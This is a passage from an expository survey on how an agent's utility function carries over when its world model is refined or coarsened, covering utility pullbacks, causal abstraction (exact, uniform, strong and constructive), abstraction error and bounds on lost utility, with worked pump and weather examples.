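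For this to happen, φ must give different mixtures to different positions in a block, and the old states in those mixtures must have different utilities. The map floor(x/10) fails the first condition because it sends every position in a block to the same old state with certainty. In the corridor, de Blanc's goal fails the second condition because the middle location is a mixture of two old locations that are both worth 0. The goal in the last column of the table meets both conditions, and the middle location gets an intermediate value of about 1.5.

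Whether de Blanc's method would produce the right kind of mixture depends on how the agent moves, which Colthurst does not specify. Suppose one move covers ten of the new positions, or stops at the end of the line if fewer than ten are left. Then floor(x/10) predicts the next block perfectly from every position, so splitting a position between two old ones would not improve the predictions. In the corridor, five locations do not fit neatly onto four, so φ splits the middle one. The reply is correct about what a stochastic map can do, but it doesn't remove Colthurst's objection, because the steps in the utility function remain when the old model is an exact summary of the new one. If one move covers a single new position, the example raises the problem of unequal time steps, which de Blanc left open.

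### Values or ignorance

The staircase looks wrong because the agent treated positions 10 and 19 alike only when it couldn't tell them apart. Indifference looks right in de Blanc's temperature example, because many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature and someone who wants a room at 20 degrees has no reason to prefer one of them. But de Blanc's method takes only two models and a utility function as input, and these don't show whether the agent was indifferent within a cell because of its values or because of the limits of its old model.

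*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, favours the first reading for humans. Everything people value exists in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so their values can survive radical changes in their beliefs about atoms and quarks. A pullback makes sense on this view. A footnote raises the further question of what happens to values if the high-level model itself changes, as it does in the corridor.

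Even a high-level category can raise new questions when an agent learns about its finer structure. Arbital asks whether an agent that wants diamonds and has just learned about neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Under a pullback, it counts as carbon if φ maps it to the old category "carbon", and a criterion like de Blanc's would choose φ by how well the old model predicts the atom's behaviour. Arbital treats this as a question of value, like how much to care about chimpanzees once one knows which parts of the human mind they share.

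Decision analysts had another answer, which was to ask the person again. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a paper first presented in 1993, consider a host choosing where to hold a party when the chance of rain is 40%. An outdoor party is worth 0 in rain and 1 in sunshine, and an indoor party is worth 0.67 and 0.57. Indoors wins, by 0.61 to 0.60. The host then divides rain into downpour and drizzle, each with a probability of 20%. A pullback would give both the old utilities of rain, and the party would stay indoors. Poh and Horvitz have the host estimate the new utilities afresh:

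| | Downpour | Drizzle | Sunshine | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Indoors | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The host now chooses to hold the party outdoors. The indoor estimates happen to satisfy Colthurst's constraint, since 0.72 and 0.62 average 0.67, but the outdoor estimates average 0.05 instead of 0, which reverses the choice. If the host had followed the constraint, the expected utilities would have stayed at 0.61 indoors and 0.60 outdoors. Colthurst's method lets an agent discover new differences within a cell, but it assumes that the cell's old utility was the correct average.

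London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, relax this assumption. They require only that the utility of a coarse act equal the average that the person expects to arrive at after reflection:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of two finer versions of the act A, and q is the probability of the first version if A is carried out. The host's average for outdoor rain could therefore rise to 0.05, provided the host had not expected it to rise.

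They prove that if reflecting does not itself lower utility, and the person thinks the two versions of their best act might differ in value, reflection strictly raises expected utility. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange they found together, and they can divide it or fight over it. Suppose dividing it is worth 5 to the arborist, because getting the seeds would be worth 8, getting the rind 2, and each is equally likely if nobody specifies the division. Once the arborist distinguishes the two divisions, the arborist can propose taking the seeds. The baker will agree, because the baker wants the rind for its zest.

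The theorem requires some chance that the finer versions differ in value. An agent on Colthurst's line would expect to gain from working out its preferences if it thought it might care about the difference between 90 and 99. If it were certain that its staircase was correct, it would expect to gain nothing and would stop at 90.

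## Exact causal abstraction and what it guarantees, 2017 to 2019

De Blanc looked for the map that brought an old model's predictions as close as possible to a new one's. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues asked instead when two causal models of the same system agree completely about the effects of interventions. When they do, an action has the same expected utility whether one computes it using the coarse utility in the coarse model or that utility's pullback in the fine model.

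### Two routes to a coarse distribution

Start with an allowed fine intervention i. One route carries out i in the fine model and applies τ to the resulting distribution. The other uses ω to translate i into a coarse intervention and carries that out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if the two routes always lead to the same distribution:

P(τ(X) = z | do(i)) = P(Z = z | do(ω(i))), for every allowed i and every coarse state z.

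Here X is the fine state and Z is the coarse state. For example, turning on only the second pump leads to success or failure with probability 0.5 each, and τ maps this to "one pump running" with the same probabilities. Setting S to 1 in the coarse model gives the same distribution.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to be surjective, so that every coarse intervention has an implementation, and to preserve order. Intervention i comes before j if j fixes every variable that i fixes, to the same values. For example, removing one light bulb comes before removing both, because a person can remove one and then the other. If i comes before j, then ω(i) must come before ω(j) or equal it.

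Two of their examples show what can happen without the order condition. In the first, X1 and X2 vary but cancel out, so their sum is 0 unless somebody intervenes. The coarse model keeps only the sum, which varies there without intervention. The two routes agree if ω sends "do nothing" to "set the sum to 0" and "set X2 to 0" to "do nothing". All the probabilities are correct, but the coarse model represents an untouched system as one that somebody has intervened on.

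In the second example, X1 is always 1. Setting X2 to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1, and setting both variables to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 0. In the fine model, a person who has set X2 to 0 can then set X1 to 0 as well. In the coarse model, they would first have to undo setting the sum to 1 before they could set it to 0. The order condition therefore matters to someone who acts in stages, even though each intervention has the right effects on its own.

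If one exact transformation maps a model of cells to a model of organs, and another maps the model of organs to a model of overall health, their composition is also exact. A utility function over health can therefore be pulled back to cells in two steps.

### Equal expected utilities

Rubenstein and colleagues do not discuss utility. The result below, its proof and its consequences follow from their definition but do not come from their paper. For any exact abstraction, any allowed intervention i and any coarse utility u whose expected values are finite,

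E[u(τ(X)) | do(i)] = E[u(Z) | do(ω(i))].

When there are finitely many states, the proof takes two steps. First, group the fine states by cell:

Σ P(x | do(i)) · u(τ(x)) = Σ u(z) · P(τ(X) = z | do(i)),

where the first sum runs over fine states x and the second over coarse states z. As before, this step works for any τ. Second, use exactness to replace P(τ(X) = z | do(i)) with P(Z = z | do(ω(i))). The right-hand side is now the coarse model's expected utility.

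For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and the first step is the change-of-variables formula. Zennaro (2022) points out in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, that the pushforward makes sense only if τ is measurable and defined on every fine outcome.

In the pump example, turning on only the second pump is equally likely to lead to success, worth 10 − 2 = 8, or failure, worth −2. The average utility is 3, and the coarse calculation for do(S=1) has the same two terms. The two models agree on the probability of every utility value, not only on the average, so Buchak's cautious decision-maker would also give each action the same value in both.

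It follows that all implementations of a coarse action have the same expected utility. If ω(i) = ω(j), the expected utilities of i and j both equal that of the coarse action they implement. This is why the two ways of running one pump both have expected utility 3.

A theorem about averages by Rubenstein and colleagues gives a larger class of examples. Suppose three fertilisers affect the yields of two plots, and each unit of any fertiliser adds 2 to the total yield, however the plots share it. Then the average yield is three times the average dose, plus noise, and a coarse model of the two averages is exact for interventions that set all three doses at once. For example, one unit of each fertiliser and three units of the first both have an average dose of 1 and, if the noise averages zero, an expected average yield of 3. If the first fertiliser added 3 per unit instead of 2, the expected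 average yields would be 3.5 and 4.5, and no coarse model of the averages could be exact. In general, with n inputs, m outputs and each unit of input adding a to the total output, the coefficient is an/m. Beckers and Halpern give it correctly, while the original theorem omits n.

A second consequence is that implementing a best coarse action gives a best allowed fine action. Let j* be a best coarse action. Because ω is surjective, some allowed fine action i* implements j*, and the two are worth the same. Any other allowed fine action i is worth the same as ω(i), which is worth no more than j*, so i is worth no more than i*. In the pump example, the best coarse action is do(S=2), worth 5, and the best fine action is turning on both pumps.

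This argument fails if ω is not surjective. Suppose the coarse model also permitted do(S=0, Y=1), which means success with no pumps running. It would be worth 10, more than any other action, but nobody could carry it out by setting pumps.

### How much one utility function can test

Conversely, if the two expected utilities agree for every bounded u and every allowed i, then the abstraction is exact, provided that ω is surjective and preserves order. The expected value of a utility that is 1 in one coarse state and 0 in all others is the probability of that state, so the two routes must give that state the same probability. Repeating this for each state shows that the distributions agree. For continuous variables, the same argument uses sets of states instead of single ones. The pump example has six coarse states, so five such utilities are enough, since the probabilities add up to 1.

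Agreement for one particular u is a weaker condition, and how much weaker depends on u. With u = 10Y − 2S, do(S=1) is worth 10p − 2, where p is the chance of success. This equals 3 only if p = 0.5, so for the pump actions, testing this one utility is as good as testing all of them. With u = −2S, which counts only running costs, a coarse model would give the right values even if its success rates were completely wrong.

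Errors can also cancel. Suppose partial success at the job is worth 5, and a coarse model predicts it for certain when one pump runs. The action is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 in the coarse model. It is also worth 3 in the fine model, where the job succeeds fully half the time and fails half the time. For someone who values partial success at only 2, the coarse model would give 0 and the fine model 3.

At the extreme, a constant utility has the same expected value in any two models. Jørgensen and colleagues run into a similar problem when they define an agent as something whose choices maximise expected utility in every context. Any choice maximises a constant utility, so describing something as an agent with that utility is consistent with whatever it does and doesn't help predict its behaviour.

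### Changes in background probabilities

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. One of their examples uses two unrelated deterministic models, such as one of a boiler and one of an election. In each model, the background conditions are certain and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If τ sends every state of one model to the actual state of the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

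The expected-utility result holds even here. If the election has a certain winner, the utility of that result pulls back to the boiler and has the same expected value there. But this is useless for making decisions, because there is only one action. Beckers and Halpern do not discuss utility either, so the claims below about the value of their stricter definitions are inferred from the definitions and examples.

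Their first remedy is the uniform transformation, which keeps τ, ω and the equations of both models fixed. It requires that, for every probability distribution over the fine model's background conditions, some distribution over the coarse model's background conditions makes the transformation exact. They prove that this is equivalent to having a map from fine background conditions to coarse ones that makes the two routes agree in every case, not only on average.

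Success rates alone don't determine whether the pump abstraction is uniform. Suppose the job succeeds if a random number E between 0 and 1 is below 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when zero, one or two pumps run. The coarse model can use the same E, so the transformation is uniform. If the distribution of E changes, both models change together.

Suppose pump 1 works well only in dry weather and pump 2 only in wet weather. When a pump suited to the weather is running, the job succeeds if E is below 0.9. Otherwise, it succeeds if E is below 0.1. If dry and wet weather are equally likely, either pump alone succeeds half the time and the original coarse model is still exact, but it is no longer exact if dry weather becomes more likely.

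| Pumps running | Expected utility, dry 50% of the time | Expected utility, dry 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Pump 1 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Pump 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

In the drier climate, do(S=1) no longer has a single value, and running pump 1 alone is better than running both. Changing the coarse model's distribution cannot fix this, because one coarse action cannot have two success rates. A uniform transformation avoids this problem for a decision-maker who may later revise their background probabilities.

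*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) treats probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from equations and noise, so it has no separate background distribution to vary. This is a reasonable way to set up the mathematics, but someone who learns that the climate has become drier still needs to know whether the coarse model remains valid.

### Tying the actions to the states

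Uniform transformations still allow ω to pair actions in strange ways. Beckers and Halpern compare two models with the same two variables, which we can call a switch and a lamp. In the coarse model, the switch controls the lamp. In the fine model, they are unconnected, and the only allowed interventions set both to "on" or both to "off". Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω send "turn on the switch and the lamp" to "turn on the switch". The transformation is uniform, and if light is worth 10, both actions are worth 10. But if someone took the coarse action literally and turned on only the switch, the lamp might stay off.

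To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern define a τ-abstraction, in which τ determines ω. Each fine intervention is compatible with a set of fine states, which τ maps to a set of coarse states. If these are exactly the coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, ω maps the fine intervention to that coarse one. Otherwise the fine intervention has no coarse counterpart. Turning on pump 1 and turning off pump 2 leaves two possible fine states, which τ maps to the two coarse states with S = 1, so the counterpart is do(S=1). Turning on pump 1 without setting pump 2 allows S = 1 and S = 2 but not S = 0, and it has no counterpart because no coarse intervention allows exactly those values.

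A τ-abstraction also requires τ to be surjective, so that every coarse state describes at least one fine state. Two different coarse utilities therefore always have different pullbacks. If no fine state mapped to some coarse state, changing that coarse state's utility would not affect the pullback.

The modeller can still choose which interventions to allow. A strong abstraction removes this choice. Every coarse intervention must have an implementation in the fine model. For every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart, intervening in the fine model and then mapping the result to the coarse model must give the same result as making the counterpart intervention in the coarse model.

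An example from Beckers and Halpern, with alarms added to make it concrete, shows how this can fail. Two alarms each have their own sensor and share a third, and an alarm sounds if either of its sensors trips. Each sensor trips with probability 1/2. The coarse model includes only the alarms. Disabling the shared sensor still leaves every combination of alarms possible, so its coarse counterpart is "do nothing". If utility is 8 when neither alarm sounds and 0 otherwise, doing nothing has an expected utility of 8 × 1/8 = 1, while disabling the shared sensor has an expected utility of 8 × 1/4 = 2. A modeller could get a τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that disable the shared sensor, but the coarse model would then be wrong about leaving the system alone.

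The requirement that every coarse intervention have an implementation can fail too. Beckers and Halpern consider a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels, where the coarse variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap in a quarter of the grid, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. Setting one count can therefore restrict the other. Someone whose utility depends on the two counts can still compare pairs of counts, but has to exclude the impossible ones.

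A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own group of fine variables, and the groups don't overlap. Some fine variables may belong to no group. The pump abstraction, with a single E deciding success, is constructive. S summarises X1 and X2, and the coarse Y summarises only the fine Y. The two terms of u = 10Y − 2S therefore pull back to terms that share no fine variables.

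By contrast, kinetic energy, ½mv², and gravitational potential energy, 9.81mh, both depend on mass. If a utility has one term for each energy, both terms contain m when pulled back to the finer model, so changing the mass directly changes both. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions.

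### Actions and policies outside the guarantee

The expected-utility result covers only the allowed interventions, though it does not require an abstraction to be uniform, strong or constructive. Suppose someone turns on pump 1 and leaves pump 2 to a timer that runs it half the time. In the original pump example, this is worth 3 half the time and 5 the other half, or 4 on average, but none of the three coarse actions is worth 4. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that all their examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if one allowed more interventions.

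The result also applies only to utilities that are pullbacks, meaning that they depend on the fine state only through the coarse state. If pump 2 keeps the neighbours awake and the owner minds, the two ways of running one pump are not equally good, even if the abstraction is exact. Likewise, the result does not apply to bandit problems, in which an agent learns by trying actions, when the fine reward depends on more than the coarse state.

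Policies that respond to fine detail can do better than any coarse action. In the weather example, with dry and wet days equally likely, the best coarse action is to run both pumps, with an expected utility of 5. Checking the weather and running the suitable pump succeeds 90% of the time and uses only one pump, so its expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7. The coarse model has no variable for the weather, so it cannot represent this policy.

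This particular advantage disappears if the transformation is uniform, because the utility of an allowed action then depends on the fine background conditions only through the coarse conditions they map to. A person who knew every fine condition could choose no better among the allowed actions than someone who knew only the coarse ones. For example, knowing the weather would not help in the version where E alone determines success.

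*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to policies of this general kind. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another, which need not be constant. In the paper's example, the fine model multiplies two integers and the coarse model records only whether each number is even. Doubling the second integer is a soft intervention because the doubled integer still varies, but its coarse counterpart fixes "the second number is even" as true.

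Other soft interventions have more than one possible counterpart. Suppose two integers are never both odd, and an intervention replaces their product with their sum. The coarse model could count the result as even exactly when both numbers are even, or exactly when they have the same parity. These rules differ only when both numbers are odd, so they give every coarse utility the same expected value. If a further intervention made both numbers odd, their sum would be even, and only the second rule would be correct. Massidda and colleagues get a unique translation by requiring agreement even for settings that occur only under such a further intervention.

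### Edited mechanisms and abstract diagrams

Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that edit an existing mechanism, such as fixing the tens digit of a number while its other digits still depend on their usual causes. Their models are deterministic and may contain loops, so a model can have several solutions or none. An exact transformation must map the set of the fine model's solutions to the set of the coarse model's solutions.

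The best and worst attainable utilities are the same in both models, but the average utility may differ. Suppose three fine solutions have pulled-back utilities of 2, 2 and 9, and the first two map to the same coarse solution. Weighting all solutions equally gives an average of about 4.3 in the fine model and 5.5 in the coarse one. To get equal expected utilities, one has to add probabilities that match under τ. Models without loops have only one solution for each set of inputs, so matching the probabilities of the inputs is enough.

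Geiger and colleagues also let τ and ω be undefined for some inputs. If ω is undefined for a fine intervention, the result doesn't determine that intervention's value, and the best fine action may be among those left out. If τ is undefined for a fine state, the pullback has no value there. Under their definition, the two routes disagree whenever a solution is a state where τ is undefined. Zennaro notes that one could instead ignore some outcomes and rescale the remaining probabilities, but that would be dangerous for a decision-maker. If τ left out a 10% chance of a burst pipe, the expected utility would be the same whether the burst lowered utility by 10 or 10,000.

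Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat an exact transformation, which translates specific fine interventions into coarse ones, as the weakest kind of abstraction. A constructive abstraction translates coarse interventions into fine ones and leaves the values open, so "set S" becomes "set X1 and X2". The two routes must agree while the pump values are still open, so the settings can also be random. For example, tossing a coin to decide between running pump 1 and running both is worth 4 in either model.

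They also describe counterfactual abstraction, based on work by Xia and Bareinboim, which requires the models to agree about what would have happened under different actions in the same circumstances. This matters to someone who feels regret. Suppose the owner runs pump 1 and loses a further 5 if the job fails but would have succeeded with pump 2. The same coarse model is exact whether E alone decides success or the weather matters. In the first case, the two pumps always succeed or fail together, so the choice is still worth 3. In the second, if dry and wet weather are equally likely, 40% of the time pump 1 fails when pump 2 would have succeeded, so the choice is worth 3 − 2 = 1.

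## When no exact map exists

Suppose pump 2 breaks. It still runs, and running it still lowers utility by 2, but it moves no water, so the job succeeds 90% of the time when pump 1 is on and 10% when it is off. The map τ still counts the running pumps, and the utility is still u = 10Y − 2S.

| Pumps running | Coarse action | P(Y=1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | do(S=0) | 0.1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
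| Pump 1 only | do(S=1) | 0.9 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Pump 2 only | do(S=1) | 0.1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both | do(S=2) | 0.9 | 9 − 4 = 5 |

The pullback is unchanged and still gives every fine state one number, but do(S=1) is now worth either 7 or −1, depending on the pump. A coarse model that weights the two pumps equally predicts success half the time, which gives do(S=1) an expected utility of 3. The best action under that model is do(S=2), worth 5, so anyone who uses the model to choose misses the action worth 7.

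Changing the coarse model's equations cannot fix this. The model has one success rate for do(S=1), while the two pumps' true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so the model must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. In 2004, Spirtes and Scheines analysed an early real case, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, and called such interventions ambiguous manipulations.

### What can go wrong

τ still covers every fine state in the broken-pump example, but a fine model can also have states that τ leaves out. Suppose a pump can also run at half speed, and this happens 10% of the time when both are switched on. The coarse model has no state with one and a half pumps running, so the pullback assigns no utility to these cases. If the other 90% of cases have an average utility of 5, and the missing utilities lie between −4 and 10 (the extremes of the old utility function), switching both pumps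 on has an expected utility between 4.1 and 5.5. One can extend the formula 10Y − 2S to S = 1.5, but someone who had only listed six utilities would have to decide on new ones.

When τ covers everything, a coarse action may still have a range of values, as do(S=1) does until someone specifies the pump. If a controller picks the pump at random, and picks pump 1 with probability w, the action has a single expected utility:

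7w − (1 − w) = 8w − 1.

This number depends on the controller as much as on the pumps. It is 3 if w = 0.5, and w must be above 0.75 for it to exceed the value of running both pumps.

A coarse model that gives every coarse action a single value can also rank the fine actions wrongly. With w = 0.5, the coarse model ranks running two pumps above running one, and running one above running none. In the fine model, pump 1 alone is better than both pumps, and pump 2 alone is worse than neither. When the fine versions of a coarse action have a range of values, the ranking isn't always wrong, because the whole range may lie between the values of the other actions.

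### Weights, worst cases, intervals and finer variables

How to value do(S=1) depends on who or what picks the pump. The table lists several ways to value it and the choice each leads to.

| Method | Value of do(S=1) | Choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 | Both pumps | 5 |
| Weight of 0.8 on pump 1 | 5.4 | One pump | 7 or −1 |
| Worst case | −1 | Both pumps | 5 |
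| Interval | −1 to 7 | One pump or both | 7, −1 or 5 |
| Separate variable for each pump | 7 and −1 | Pump 1 | 7 |

Weights make sense if some mechanism determines the implementation and we know which implementations it tends to produce. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, one could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the warmth evenly. Without such knowledge, the weights are hard to justify. A commenter on *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post explaining the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, argued that nobody has a principled way to weight the many possible worlds in which "X is the case". The commenter thought that this problem affects all counterfactual statements, and that causal models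 merely hide it.

Using the worst case requires no weights and guarantees at least 5 here, but it gives up the chance of 7. It can also make the value of an ordinary action depend on a far-fetched implementation, such as the superheated corner. An interval keeps all the information but may not settle the choice. Here it rules out running no pumps, since that is worth 1 and running both is worth 5, but it leaves open whether to run one or two.

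If the owner picks the pump, the right value for do(S=1) is 7, because the owner can choose the better option. But the owner has to know which pump works, and the count doesn't include that, so the coarse variable has to be refined to add it. With two pumps, this restores all four settings of the fine model, but in larger systems the refined model can have far fewer values than the fine one. Ten pumps have 1,024 settings. If one is broken and success depends only on how many of the others are running, a coarse model needs 20 values to record a count from 0 to 9 and whether the broken pump is on, compared with 11 for a plain count.

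One could also forbid running pump 2 alone. Then do(S=1) has one implementation, and a coarse model with a 90% success rate for one pump is exact. But someone who turns on pump 2 alone would get no warning from this model.

### Measuring how far off a coarse model is

Beckers and colleagues argue that coarse models in science are generally only approximate. Their main example is a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned in 2016 from detailed maps of wind and sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific. One state of its coarse temperature variable matches El Niño, but the model's predictions are not perfect.

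Beckers and colleagues measure the error using a distance between coarse states. For each allowed fine intervention, they take the distance between the coarse state that actually results and the one the coarse model predicts, then average it over the background conditions. The error is the largest of these averages. They pair fine background conditions with coarse ones in whichever way makes this error smallest. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact.

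In the pump models, a random number E between 0 and 1 can decide success. With one pump running, the coarse model predicts success if E is below 0.5. If pump 1 is running, the job succeeds if E is below 0.9, so the prediction is wrong when E lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If pump 2 is running, the job succeeds only if E is below 0.1, so the prediction is wrong when E lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If each wrong prediction counts as a distance of 1, the error is 0.4 in both cases.

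They also define a version that takes a weighted average of the distances over the ways of carrying out each coarse action. With equal weights, the error for the pumps is still 0.4, although the coarse model predicts the average success rate exactly. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel because the definition averages their sizes. That suits someone who cares about each occasion, but it is too strict for someone who cares only about the long-run average.

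Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the modeller, because one researcher may want to predict people's heights and another their gender. They also suggest measuring the probability of an error above some threshold, for people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. For a decision-maker, a natural distance between two coarse states is the difference in their utility. A wrong prediction of success then counts as an error of 10, and the error for the pumps is 10 × 0.4 = 4, which is the gap between the coarse value of 3 and each of the true values, 7 and −1.

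Another approach is to compare the two distributions directly. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, summing over coarse states z.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The abstraction error is the largest total variation distance between the two routes, over all allowed interventions. For the broken pump, the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

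*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, following earlier work by Rischel. This is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from the mixture halfway between them. Unlike the divergence in de Blanc's method, it is symmetric and always finite. With natural logarithms, the distance for the pumps is about 0.32. The total variation distance is at most √2 times as large, so here it is at most about 0.45.

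Errors in total variation are easy to track when someone simplifies a model in stages. Suppose a model of organs summarises a model of cells with an error of 0.1, and a model of overall health summarises the organs with an error of 0.05. Applying a map to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, because every event involving overall health corresponds to an event involving organs. The first error therefore adds at most 0.1 to the error in predictions about health, for a total of at most 0.15. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) uses category theory to study errors that compose in this way.

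Errors measured with other distances can grow when τ maps the fine model to the coarse one. Suppose the fine model predicts a pressure of 4.99 bar when the true pressure is 5.01, and τ classifies anything above 5 as "unsafe". An error of 0.02 in the fine model then becomes an error of 1 in the coarse one. Beckers and colleagues prove that an error of α in the fine model can become as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches such an error (50 in this example). If one instead abstracts exactly and then approximates the coarse model with error α, the total error is at most α.

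They also show that if each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables, one can always change the fine model's equations so that the coarse model becomes exact. In the broken pump example, the changed equations could describe two working pumps. Someone using the coarse model therefore makes the same mistake as someone who doesn't know that pump 2 is broken.

### From abstraction error to lost utility

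A small abstraction error limits how much a decision-maker can lose. Let P be the distribution over coarse states that really follows an action, and Q the coarse model's prediction. Because P and Q each sum to 1, subtracting the lowest utility from u doesn't change the difference between the two expected utilities:

Σ (P(z) − Q(z)) · u(z) = Σ (P(z) − Q(z)) · (u(z) − u_min).

Only states where P is larger than Q add to the right-hand side. The differences at those states sum to TV(P, Q), and each is multiplied by at most u_max − u_min. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, so

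|E_P[u] − E_Q[u]| ≤ (u_max − u_min) · TV(P, Q).

Over all six coarse states, the pump utility ranges from −4 to 10, so the error in value is at most 14 × 0.4 = 5.6. The actual error is 4. With exactly one pump running, utility can only be 8 or −2, and this smaller range lowers the bound to 10 × 0.4 = 4.

Now let V(i) be the true value of fine action i, let C(i) be the value that the coarse model gives to its coarse counterpart, and suppose the two never differ by more than δ. Let i* be the best fine action, and let i′ be an implementation of the coarse model's best action. Then

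V(i*) ≤ C(i*) + δ ≤ C(i′) + δ ≤ V(i′) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because i′ implements the action that the coarse model values most. Following the coarse model therefore loses at most 2δ. For the pumps, δ = 4, so the loss is at most 8. The actual loss is 7 − 5 = 2.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose the electricity supply can run only one pump at a time. The coarse model then assigns a utility of 3 to do(S=1) and 1 to do(S=0), so do(S=1) ranks higher. Someone who carries it out with pump 2 gets −1 instead of 7, a loss of the full 8.

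By the same reasoning, a coarse choice is safe if the coarse model's best action leads every other coarse action by more than 2δ, because no fine action that implements another coarse action can then be better. In the earlier example where the two ways of running one pump were worth 2.8 and 3.2, 2δ was 0.4 and running both pumps led by 2, so the choice was safe. With the broken pump, the lead is still 2 but 2δ is 8, so the condition fails. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) has a similar bound with a factor of two and an extra term for mismatched rewards.

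Errors accumulate when an agent makes many decisions in a row. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in value when the coarse model is slightly wrong about both rewards and transitions and the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so total values lie between 0 and 10. An error of 0.01 in every reward adds up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. A total variation error of 0.01 in every transition matters more, because each one can change the expected future value by 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09, and these changes can add up to 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

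Such bounds can also help decide when to refine a model. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning values within a coarse model. The error in its values is at most the sum of the learning error and the abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. The paper recommends starting with a coarse model and refining it once the learning error falls below the abstraction error. After that point, more learning in the same model can remove only the smaller part of the bound.

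### Weights from past behaviour

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* weights each implementation by how often it occurred in the past. It merges two insurance plans as "cheap". Claims succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, the same success rates as the two pumps. Two companies sell both plans. Of the first company's cheap-plan customers, 80% have the better plan, compared with 20% of the second company's. A cheap plan therefore has a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

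In the fine model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still matters after the plan is fixed as "cheap", because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. The coarse causal diagram therefore needs an extra arrow from the company to the claim. The paper proves that a model built this way agrees with the fine one on every question expressible in coarse terms, including counterfactual ones, provided that each coarse intervention is interpreted as this weighted mixture.

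The weights are a problem for a decision-maker because they describe how people chose before. Suppose the day shift has used pump 1 for 80% of its single-pump runs and the night shift for 20%. In the coarse model, do(S=1) is then worth 5.4 by day and 0.6 by night, so running one pump is better by day and running two is better by night. If the day shift later learns that pump 2 is broken and always uses pump 1, do(S=1) is worth 7 instead of 5.4. The method works best for predicting the effect of a policy, such as "sell more cheap plans", when the people who carry it out will keep their old habits.

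### Changes in background conditions

An abstraction can also be accurate under current conditions and fail when they change, as it did for the pumps that depended on the weather. Uniform transformations exclude such cases because they must hold for every distribution over the background conditions. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, consider this requirement too demanding for abstractions learned from data, because meeting it would require data from infinitely many environments. They instead require an abstraction to hold over a limited set of plausible environments.

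Their method starts from data collected in one environment for each model. It considers every distribution of the background noise within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data, and picks the τ with the smallest worst-case error over that set. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Setting the maximum distance to zero means treating the distribution in the data as exact, as earlier methods did. The method assumes that noise is added to each variable and that τ is linear. In their experiments, it did better than earlier methods when the environment shifted, and it also performed well when the assumed causal structure or intervention map was wrong.

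The weather example shows how such a set can help. If the chance of dry weather is between 40% and 60%, pump 1 alone succeeds between 42% and 58% of the time, and so does pump 2. The coarse model's figure of 50% is then wrong by at most 8 percentage points, so its value for do(S=1) is off by at most 0.8. Running both pumps is ahead by 2, so it remains the best choice. It stops being best only when one kind of weather has a probability above 75%.

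However, Felekis and colleagues take the worst case only over environments and average the error over interventions. The bound on lost utility requires a small error for every action, because the best action may be one that the coarse model gets wrong. Suppose the coarse model is right about 98 of 100 equally weighted interventions but has an error of 0.4 for running pump 1 alone and for running pump 2 alone. The average error is only 0.008. But if running pump 1 alone is best, with a utility of 7, and the coarse model leads the decision-maker to run both pumps, the loss is still 2.

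### Losses that learning cannot remove

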